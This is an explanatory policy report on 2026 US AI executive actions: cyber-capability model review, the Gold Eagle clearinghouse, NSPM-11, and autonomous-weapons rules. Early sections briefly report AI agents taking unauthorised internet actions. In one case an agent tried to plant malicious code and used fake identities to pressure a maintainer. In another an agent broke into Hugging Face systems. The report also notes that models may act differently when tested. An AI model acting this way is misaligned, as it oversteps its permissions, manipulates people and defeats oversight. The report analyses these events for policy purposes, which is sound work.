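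Coverage depends only on a model's cyber capability. The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Misuse includes cyberattacks, the only kind Section 3 deals with, as well as help with chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop the system, and systemic risks include mass job losses. A model with ordinary hacking skills would fall below the threshold even if it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

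Loss of control can involve hacking, but a cyber benchmark would miss much of the problem. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A capability test shows whether a model can carry out such an attack when asked, but gives little information about whether it would start one unasked.

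### Models that never leave the company

The access period depends on a planned release, so a model that a developer keeps for its own use may never reach it. A company might use such a model for months to write software or do research, even if the model's hacking skills were well above the threshold. Section 3(b)(i) partly addresses this by letting the developer ask for a determination on any model "under development", which would tell the government that the model exists. But the developer decides whether to ask, and even if the government found the model to be covered, there would be no release date from which to count the 30 days. The developer could still offer access on its own terms.

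The framework seems to have widened this gap. By encouraging companies to submit models close to release, officials gave up some of the early warning that reviewing models "under development" would have allowed. There are sensible reasons to wait, since early versions change so quickly that a test in June may reveal little about the product in September, and every extra copy of an unfinished model has to be guarded.

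A model can do harm before anyone plans to release it. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards to test how well it could find and exploit software flaws in a supposedly isolated environment. A review tied to release dates would come too late for this kind of accident, though an earlier review might not have prevented it either, since the failure lay in the company's own test. According to Axios, the finished framework contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release.

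### Open-weight models

The order does not mention open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, modify and run, but part of the review could work for them. For example, a developer could give the government access on 1 September, let partners use the model from 1 October and publish the files on 1 November. After that, the developer could not withdraw the files, and users could remove the safeguards. Review before release therefore matters more for these models than for closed ones, whose developers can add restrictions later or cut off a customer.

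On 4 August, the White House told major developers that the framework excluded open models, and the text reportedly adds that nothing in it restricts them after release. The order itself contains no such exception, since its threshold applies to "an AI model" of any kind. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth".

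Nextgov reports that the administration argues open models cost less, help academic research and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive data to a supplier. Cairncross also argued that formal regulation would be "obsolete" within 48 hours and that a "flexible, adaptable structure" for exchanging information would work better. Competition with China may be another reason. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot publish increasingly capable open-weight models and would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, so a review would slow only their American competitors.

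These are good reasons to promote open models and to keep any review short, but they don't justify excluding an open model from voluntary review when it crosses the government's own threshold. Defenders would most need a head start against a model that every attacker could soon download. The exclusion did little harm while the strongest models were closed, but it will matter more as open models catch up.

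### The case for a narrow test

One practical argument for testing only cyber capability is that it gives fairly clear results quickly, because testers can run an attack on a sealed computer and see whether it works. They can't do the same with a biological weapon, so they use substitutes such as expert questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and specialists disagree about how much a high score on these proves. Loss of control is even harder to test, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

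Each added subject would require more time and more agencies, and Trump had already rejected a draft with a 90-day window. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a "sturdier foundation" for review than Biden's 2023 order. On this view, the agencies can start with the risk they measure best and add others later.

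The argument is a persuasive reason to leave biology out of the first version, especially since CAISI can test for other national security risks under its separate agreements with developers. It doesn't justify leaving out internal or open-weight models, because their hacking skills are no harder to measure than other models'. It also holds only if the government keeps to the narrow test. The framework's definition refers to "national security risks" without defining them, so it could be read to cover almost anything, and developers can't easily agree to a limit they can't identify. On 13 October, more than two months after the agencies finished the framework, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

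## Who gets early access, and how is it meant to improve cyber defence?

A model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so the order's early-access scheme gives trusted partners the model before the public. If a developer released it to everyone at once, an attacker would need only one flaw that worked, while defenders would have to find the same flaw, repair it and install the repair on every machine that runs the software. With early access, the partners can search important software and fix the flaws they find, so that fewer easy targets remain when the public gets the model.

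Early access improves cyber defence only if defenders can repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere. Other models can catch up quickly, as GPT-5.5 did with Mythos Preview, so the speed of repair matters as much as the choice of partners.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

Suppose a bank with early access runs a new model on an open-source program that thousands of other organisations also use. Several things have to happen before anyone is safer:

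1. The model reports a possible flaw, and someone checks that it is real.
2. The bank tells the people who maintain the program. If ten other partners found the same flaw, the maintainers get ten more reports.
3. The maintainers write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else.
4. They publish the patch, and companies whose products contain the program add it to their own updates.
5. Each organisation installs the update, which may mean shutting down a system that customers or patients depend on.

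AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the steps that follow. Luta Security, a consultancy run by the vulnerability-disclosure expert Katie Moussouris, describes open-source maintainers as "drowning in the output". Checking reports has become easier because organisations have learned to separate real flaws from ones the AI has invented, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Most of the remaining delay comes after checking. Many maintainers are volunteers who can't keep up with fixes, and suppliers often struggle to trace which programs their products depend on. Operators of custom-built industrial equipment may be unable to patch it at all.

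Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to build an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes. In March, the security company Mandiant said attacks were arriving an average of seven days before the patches. Early access lets partners do the first four steps before attackers have the model. It does less for a small hospital that takes three weeks to install updates, since the patch may alert attackers to a flaw they had missed.

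### Trusted partners and small operators

The order provides two routes to early access. Under the first, in section 3, the developer and the government jointly choose trusted partners "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", according to the Federal Register text. The phrase "promote secure innovation" is broad enough to include a company that runs no infrastructure. The most useful partners would probably be those that maintain widely used software, because each fix they make protects every user who installs it, while a bank that fixes its in-house code mainly protects itself and its customers.

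Early access is also a commercial advantage. A security company that has the model a month before its rivals could sell protection they can't match. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, warns in *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) of regulatory capture, in which companies bend a policy to their own benefit. The group prefers disclosure led by the AI industry and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. But Glasswing raised the same problem, since Anthropic gave early access to several of the world's largest technology companies. Staged access will benefit some firms no matter who chooses them. Some critics have proposed publishing the selection criteria, which would at least let a rejected firm see why it wasn't chosen.

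The second route is section 2(c), which gave CISA until 2 July to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. These may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA's binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies, so CISA can't use one to make a developer supply a model or a hospital use it. A rural hospital also runs mostly software that other companies wrote, so it could do little about a flaw except report it and wait for a fix. It probably needs prompt patches and someone to install them more than it needs the model.

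### CISA's directive

Section 2(c) also called for directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems and to expand AI-enabled defensive services. On 10 June, well before the deadline, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on how agencies should prioritise security updates. CISA had probably started work on it before Trump signed the order. Its acting director said on 4 June that a directive was coming, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026), and CISA's notice of the directive doesn't mention the order.

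Agencies must now rank each flaw by four criteria:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers are already using
- whether an attacker could automate the exploit
- how much control a successful attacker would gain

The directive shortens the deadline for the most urgent repairs to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. It also lets agencies put off low-risk repairs. Agencies must list the systems they expose to the internet and, in some cases, check whether an intruder got in before the patch, which makes sense if attacks often happen before systems are patched.

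CISA applied the rules in a prominent case in October, after researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. It added both flaws to its catalogue on Monday 26 October and told civilian agencies to patch them by Thursday (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). By then six days had passed since the flaws first caused worldwide alarm, although CISA had already urged everyone to patch. It was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. An agency can't meet a three-day limit if it spends the first two days looking for the affected machines, so the duty to keep a list may matter as much as the deadline.

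The directive also affects some private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, announced that its matching rules on finding and fixing flaws would become mandatory by 7 December 2026. CISA encouraged other organisations to adopt similar practices, partly because of AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time left to fix them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

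Directive 26-04 covers only the first of section 2(c)'s aims. CISA does not seem to have issued a later directive on defensive services or on access for small operators, though the order allowed it to address these through other guidance.

Separate clauses cover military and intelligence networks, with the same 2 July deadline. The Secretary of War and the Committee on National Security Systems both had to put cyber defence first through "appropriate and expeditious action". Neither clause requires a published document or sets a measurable target, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether officials had complied.

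### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The order gave the Treasury until 2 July to form the clearinghouse. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank flaws.

Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University's federally funded Software Engineering Institute. Software analyses and ranks the reports, then passes them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts can arrange coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and withholds the details from the public until a fix is ready. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first and work on fixes. Officials also planned to search for flaws with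 closed models such as Mythos.

Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. The White House credited open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies with helping to build Gold Eagle but named none of them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) listed Anthropic as a likely participant. There seems to be no public count of the flaws Gold Eagle has received, validated or helped to fix. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the initiative had helped.

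Specialists disagree about which of the clearinghouse's tasks are worth doing. The order calls for it to "deconflict" scanning, so that several teams don't search the same code. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that this works only for those who take part, since researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like, and that coordinating the government's own scans is a more realistic aim. There was more support for using Gold Eagle in the later steps, such as getting patches installed, where most of the delay occurs. The government knows which systems foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can tell developers what to repair first. It can also publicise fixes that users have written for software its makers no longer support. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*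 that sharing this information would particularly help local governments and other small operators.

### Objections to the clearinghouse

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security firm Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle. He said private companies were already coordinating repairs, and Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws before the administration cut the agency back and froze many of its partnerships. He would restaff CISA and rebuild those partnerships. Industry has moved quickly. Within a few months, IBM and Red Hat launched a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, and the software security firm Chainguard launched Athena. But Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, saw a place for Gold Eagle. He thought few people would report a flaw there first, but that they might turn to it when one needed national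 coordination.

Stamos's point about CISA is harder to answer. The Treasury has close ties to the large banks that were among the first users of Mythos, but Moussouris argued that it has neither experience of coordinating repairs nor the trust of researchers. This may matter less in practice, because CISA helps to run Gold Eagle and researchers already know the CERT Coordination Center. But Moussouris also warned that the centre lacks the money for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive said reports could wait weeks or months as a result. A delay that long could use up the head start that early access is meant to provide. The White House said it had built Gold Eagle with existing resources, and officials are relying on automation to handle the volume. Automation can remove duplicate reports, but it is less likely to persuade overworked volunteers to fix flaws quickly.

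Theft is another worry, because a database of serious, unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target", in Moussouris's words. A hacker could steal from one place what would otherwise take a thousand break-ins. The government's own record is not reassuring either. Luta Security points out that access keys to CISA's cloud systems sat in a public code repository for six months. Officials told The Record in July that they were building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks. Lorenc expects that most reports will still go straight to maintainers, which would limit both how much a thief could steal and how much good Gold Eagle could do. It would probably be safest to keep little in the database and delete technical details once a maintainer has them.

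Companies might also hesitate because the NSA advises on the clearinghouse and could use unpatched flaws for foreign spying as well as defence. The order sets no rule on whether the NSA may exploit flaws reported to Gold Eagle.

Reporting a flaw could also expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). For example, if a bank reports a flaw in its own systems in July and thieves use it in August, the report is evidence that the bank knew. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given little detail on how it would protect companies that come forward. He suggested amending the law to protect them.

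The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Officials described the act as the legal basis for Gold Eagle. As of July, it was due to expire in September, and a senior official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. A voluntary clearinghouse depends on companies' confidence in this protection, and their lawyers have a reason to advise waiting if the law is always close to expiry.

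### Grants, hiring and prosecutions

A smaller provision of the order gave the White House budget office until 2 July to determine whether any existing grant programmes had money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". It doesn't require the office to award any of that money. It also focuses on detection, which AI has already made fast, even though the shortage is of people to write and install fixes.

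The hiring provision more directly addresses the real shortage, which is of skilled staff. It gave the federal personnel office until 1 August to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the government through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme for technologists. It doesn't set a number of hires or reserve any for CISA.

Section 4 requires the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit further crimes once inside. It cites existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and adds no new offences or penalties, which only Congress could create. Prosecutions may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but are unlikely to deter hackers who work for foreign governments. The cited laws generally require intent, so prosecutors would have a harder case if an AI agent broke into a system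 that its operator had never told it to attack.

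## What does NSPM-11 tell military and intelligence agencies to do?

NSPM-11 sets out how military and intelligence agencies should use AI, but leaves most of the detail to policies due by 3 September or 3 October 2026. Trump cancelled the Biden administration's list of forbidden uses on the day he signed the memorandum, three months before a replacement was due.

### The four pillars

Section 2 of the memorandum, in the White House text, groups the policy into four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

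*Adoption* means an agency must look for missions where AI would help and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It must also work with developers so that its staff get the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Trump did not specify which barriers are unnecessary, so officials could use this wording to justify dropping a safety test as well as a duplicate form.

*Adaptation* means starting with commercial or open-source AI, from large and small suppliers, and fitting it to the job. An agency may customise a system or build its own if security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It should then share the result with other agencies where possible.

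Under *assurance*, agencies must make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operates within the law. They must test it for security as well as performance. They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable a system troops depend on.

Under the *accountability* pillar, agencies may not build or use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, or give it an ideological slant. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. For example, if an AI tool searches Americans' messages without legal authority, the head of the agency is accountable, even if a contractor built the tool.

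### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

Section 6 defines the four properties that the assurance pillar requires. Suppose the Army uses a model to look for missile launchers in drone video.

- **Reliability** is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The model consistently finds launchers in the clear daylight for which its makers designed it.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up performance "under a variety of circumstances", including some outside the intended conditions. The model still works in fog, or when the enemy drapes netting over a launcher.
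- **Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. The Army can train or instruct the model to look for launchers and ignore lorries of a similar size.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Staff notice that the model has started labelling school buses as launchers, and they stop using it.

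The definitions set no minimum scores, so an agency still has to decide how many missed launchers are too many. The definition of controllability also leaves open when a person must be able to step in, so correcting the model after a strike on a bus would arguably meet it.

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the standard to mean that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong". That would be a good rule, but it is stricter than the memo's text. Nguyen also points out that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, which makes the testing methods due in October especially important.

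### The September and October deadlines

| Due | Task | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 September | Plan computing facilities and an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget office |
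| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not specified |
| 3 October | Update procurement to bring in models from several vendors quickly | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units |
| 3 October | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | Director of National Intelligence, secretaries of War and Energy, and NSA director |
| 3 October | Submit standard testing methods | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence |
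| 3 October | Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director |
| 3 October | Introduce AI training for staff | Director of National Intelligence and Secretary of War |
| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Personnel office |

Security partnerships with AI developers were also due by 3 October. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists ending contracts with uncooperative vendors among the 90-day tasks, but that section of NSPM-11 has no deadline.

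The procurement task responds to the complaint that the public often gets new models before national security staff do. An intelligence analyst might have a better model on a phone at home than on a classified computer at work. The exchanges address a related problem, which is that agencies keep their work on separate secure networks. If the Navy built a good model for reading satellite images, the exchange could let the CIA use it instead of building its own.

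The training must cover how to use current AI and what its limits are. The reserve would be specialists from outside government who could help when needed, but the personnel office only had to "initiate efforts to establish" it by October.

It is unclear how many of these tasks agencies had completed by December. An agency could meet its deadline for the testing methods or the risk strategy without the public seeing anything, because both go to White House officials for review first. The annex is secret, and the test range depends on money from Congress.

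Some tasks have no deadline. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise gathering intelligence on foreign AI, and the Secretary of State must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The Energy Department is to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science.

### What Directive 3000.09 required before the update

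Trump told the Department of Defense to update *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a version of the autonomous weapons policy it first issued in 2012. Under that policy, a weapon is *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It is *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on one chosen ship is semi-autonomous. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is too general to count as a selected target.

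The central rule is that both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgment over the drone's attacks beforehand by choosing the area, hours and type of target. The appropriate level would presumably be higher in a city than in an empty desert.

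Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means a person approves each attack, but the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require such approval.

Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators need a clear way to switch its functions on and off, and engineers must be able to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways.

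Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to bystanders and has had a legal review. The weapon may need new approval if its algorithms or intended targets later change substantially.

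The exemptions from senior review cover semi-autonomous weapons, certain non-lethal weapons used against equipment, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a section on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a catalogue of AI laws.

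The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons. A program that only recommends targets to a person could therefore avoid the senior reviews, even if its users approve hundreds of recommendations a day. The exclusion for non-weapons matters more now that general-purpose models help plan attacks. NOTUS reports that models such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. Early in that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, though there is no clear evidence that AI caused the mistake.

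*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap but would also put many more programs through a process designed for drones and missiles. A narrower option is to review only software whose recommendations commanders usually accept without an independent check.

### Has the Pentagon updated the directive?

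The Pentagon seems not to have publicly announced a new version of the directive, or a delay, by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It could have issued the update without publicity, but it released the 2023 version in full. The 2023 rules probably still applied, since a directive normally stays in force until the department replaces or cancels it.

Officials have said little about how they apply the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that they repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon or how much time they add.

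The Pentagon has continued to prepare for wider use of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. An internal memo of 30 November calls for the command to reach its first stage of operation by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

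Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the 90-day deadline a week after Trump set it. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that allies might close their bases or airspace to US forces after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked for answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported the week after the letter that he had not yet received any.

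Section 3(a) of the memorandum leaves open whether his fear is justified. It requires the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, which could mean keeping the reviews as they are. But the update must also be consistent with section 2, where Trump told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment" and uses "human oversight" only once, in a complaint about how America's competitors use AI.

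Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official under Biden, is less worried. He wrote that people already expected an update and that one made sense given how fast the technology was changing. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is reasonable, because soldiers are among the first people a faulty weapon endangers, but it is less reassuring about civilians.

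Congress could settle part of the question by law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though NOTUS notes that it doesn't define the phrase. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

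### The Biden rules that Trump rescinded

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, was also meant to promote the use of AI. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* reproduces its full title, which includes the words "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Fulfill National Security Objectives". The limits were mostly in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. Trump's memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework because officials wrote it to carry out a section of NSM-25.

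The framework prohibited nine uses of AI in national security systems. The second column of this table shows what applies to each under the memorandum's public text and general law.

| Use that the framework prohibited | What covers it now |
|---|---|
| Profiling, targeting or tracking people solely because they exercise their legal rights | The ban on unlawful surveillance, and the Constitution |
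| Unlawfully restricting free speech or the right to a lawyer | The ban on censorship for speech; the Constitution for both |
| Unlawfully disadvantaging people because of traits such as race, sex, religion or disability | The Constitution and discrimination law |
| Inferring a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason | No specific rule; general privacy law |
| Inferring traits such as religion, race or political identity solely from biometric data, such as a face | No specific rule; general privacy and discrimination law |
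| Estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight | The assurance pillar's testing requirement and the law of war; no specific rule on oversight |
| Making the final decision on a person's immigration status or asylum claim | No specific rule; immigration law |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning readers | No specific rule |
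| Removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | No specific rule; general language on the chain of command |

The rescission probably changes least where the framework banned conduct that was already unlawful. The framework also banned uses that might otherwise be legal, through its prohibitions on inferring emotions or religion and its rule on nuclear weapons. The Senate's defence bill would partly replace the nuclear rule by forbidding the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

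The framework allowed "high-impact" uses, but only with extra safeguards. It named seven:

- **Tracking or identifying people in real time solely by biometrics, for military or police action.** The memorandum bans this only where the surveillance is unauthorised or unlawful.
- **Labelling someone a suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat.** Constitutional protections still apply, but the memorandum has no specific rule.
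- **Determining a person's immigration status.** Immigration law applies.
- **Activities on the Biden administration's list of sensitive uses for civilian agencies, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration.** The new governance policy should follow the Trump administration's civilian rules where appropriate.
- **Work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could accidentally become weapons.** The assurance pillar requires testing, and existing safety laws apply.
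- **Malicious software that lets AI rewrite code dangerously, spread by itself or damage infrastructure without human oversight.** The assurance pillar applies, but Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber weapons.
- **Producing finished intelligence analysis solely with AI.** Only the general requirements for reliability and testing apply.

Rescinding the framework didn't change the rules for autonomous weapons, which it had left to Directive 3000.09. The framework also required safeguards for AI that influenced hiring, promotion, dismissal or medical decisions about federal staff. The memorandum doesn't mention these uses, although employment law still covers them.

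Before starting a high-impact use, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and risks, and not proceed if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. It had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to train operators not to over-rely on the system and give staff a protected way to report misuse. The memorandum keeps the testing but doesn't mention most of the other steps.

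The new governance policy could bring many of them back. It must include "implementation and reporting requirements" and be as consistent as appropriate with the administration's rules for civilian agencies, which require impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. But the old framework ended on 5 June and the new policy wasn't due until 3 September, so for at least part of the summer agencies had no common public list of forbidden uses, though their own internal rules may have prohibited some.

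### Surveillance and civil liberties

Under the memorandum, agencies "shall neither" develop nor use AI for unlawful surveillance, and their use of AI "must always" be consistent with civil liberties. This wording is stronger than EPIC, a privacy group, suggests when it argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC's criticism is more convincing when applied to procedure. The framework required an official to examine a sensitive use before it began. The accountability pillar makes commanders responsible for obeying the law, but it doesn't require them to record how they reached their decision or show it to anyone else.

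A ban on *unlawful* surveillance also adds little where the law is permissive or unclear. Suppose an agency buys location records from data brokers, then uses AI to work out who attends a mosque. If its lawyers conclude that each step is legal, the ban doesn't apply. The framework would have forbidden the agency to track people solely because they practised their religion, whatever the source of the data.

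Nguyen thinks the main question the memorandum leaves open is whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides the limits on surveillance. Nguyen wants Congress to decide. The Senate bill would set some limits by forbidding the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

The privacy language is also narrow in whom it covers. It refers to laws protecting "American citizens", while the framework used "US persons", which in surveillance law also includes permanent residents. The difference may have little effect in court, because the Constitution protects many non-citizens, but it could affect which groups an agency considers when it writes its own rules.

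### Is the emphasis on speed justified?

Trump justifies the push for speed by saying that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors pressed ahead. The memorandum doesn't name China, but China is clearly the main competitor. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date in six months and that the military has to be able to respond to what its adversaries bring into battle. A former Army aviation officer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, also sees delay as a problem and uses autonomous drones to examine the barriers that will slow the military's adoption of AI.

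The memorandum's provisions on procurement, computing power and shared models fit this argument well. An agency that takes a year to approve a model will often get one that its developer has already replaced. Buying from several suppliers also protects the agency if one fails or withdraws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the updated policies and the recruitment of technical staff, according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

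The argument is weaker as a reason for rescinding the framework. Most of its nine prohibitions had little to do with fighting China. For example, a ban on inferring people's religion from their faces would not delay a drone programme. The required assessments and tests could cause delays, but they also catch faults that an enemy could exploit, so skipping them might not give the military an advantage for long.

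There is also some evidence that written safeguards constrained the Pentagon less than Trump suggested. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. According to officials, the Pentagon was building AI weapons and other projects that did not always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects surveyed included systems to recognise targets and see through camouflage. If project teams could already depart from the guidelines, removing rules may speed up their work less than Trump hoped, and good rules in an updated directive would not be enough without someone to enforce them.

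Horowitz likewise finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change in the memorandum as a whole, and he thinks a human chain of command is the right basis for governing military AI. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the policy responsibly, because it has acted as though "executive power has no constraints". As a former Biden official, he may be inclined to distrust it. Still, there is some support for his concern in the memorandum, which requires waiver reports, testing methods and the risk strategy to go to White House officials but doesn't require agencies to send any of them to Congress.

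## What must AI companies accept to sell to national security agencies?

Under NSPM-11, a company that sells AI to the military or the intelligence agencies must give up any power to switch the system off or change it without the government's approval. It can also lose its contracts if officials decide it has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has also demanded that suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic refused that term in February. When Trump signed the memorandum in June, the company was suing the government over the penalties that followed its refusal.

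### The ban on outside control

Section 2(c) of the White House text requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" any AI system that American personnel rely on for their missions. The test is whether a supplier is able to do these things, so one that has an off switch may fail even if it has promised never to use it. An agency could comply by running its own copy of a model on computers the supplier can't reach. Compliance is harder when the supplier hosts the model, because the supplier can turn off the servers.

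The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" come right after "materially modify", and it is unclear whether they also apply to disabling a system. If they do, a supplier can keep an off switch but needs permission to use it; otherwise, it can't have one at all. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* and Nguyen, the former NSA official, both take the words to cover disabling as well. That reading is more workable, because an agency might want its supplier to shut down a system that hackers had taken over.

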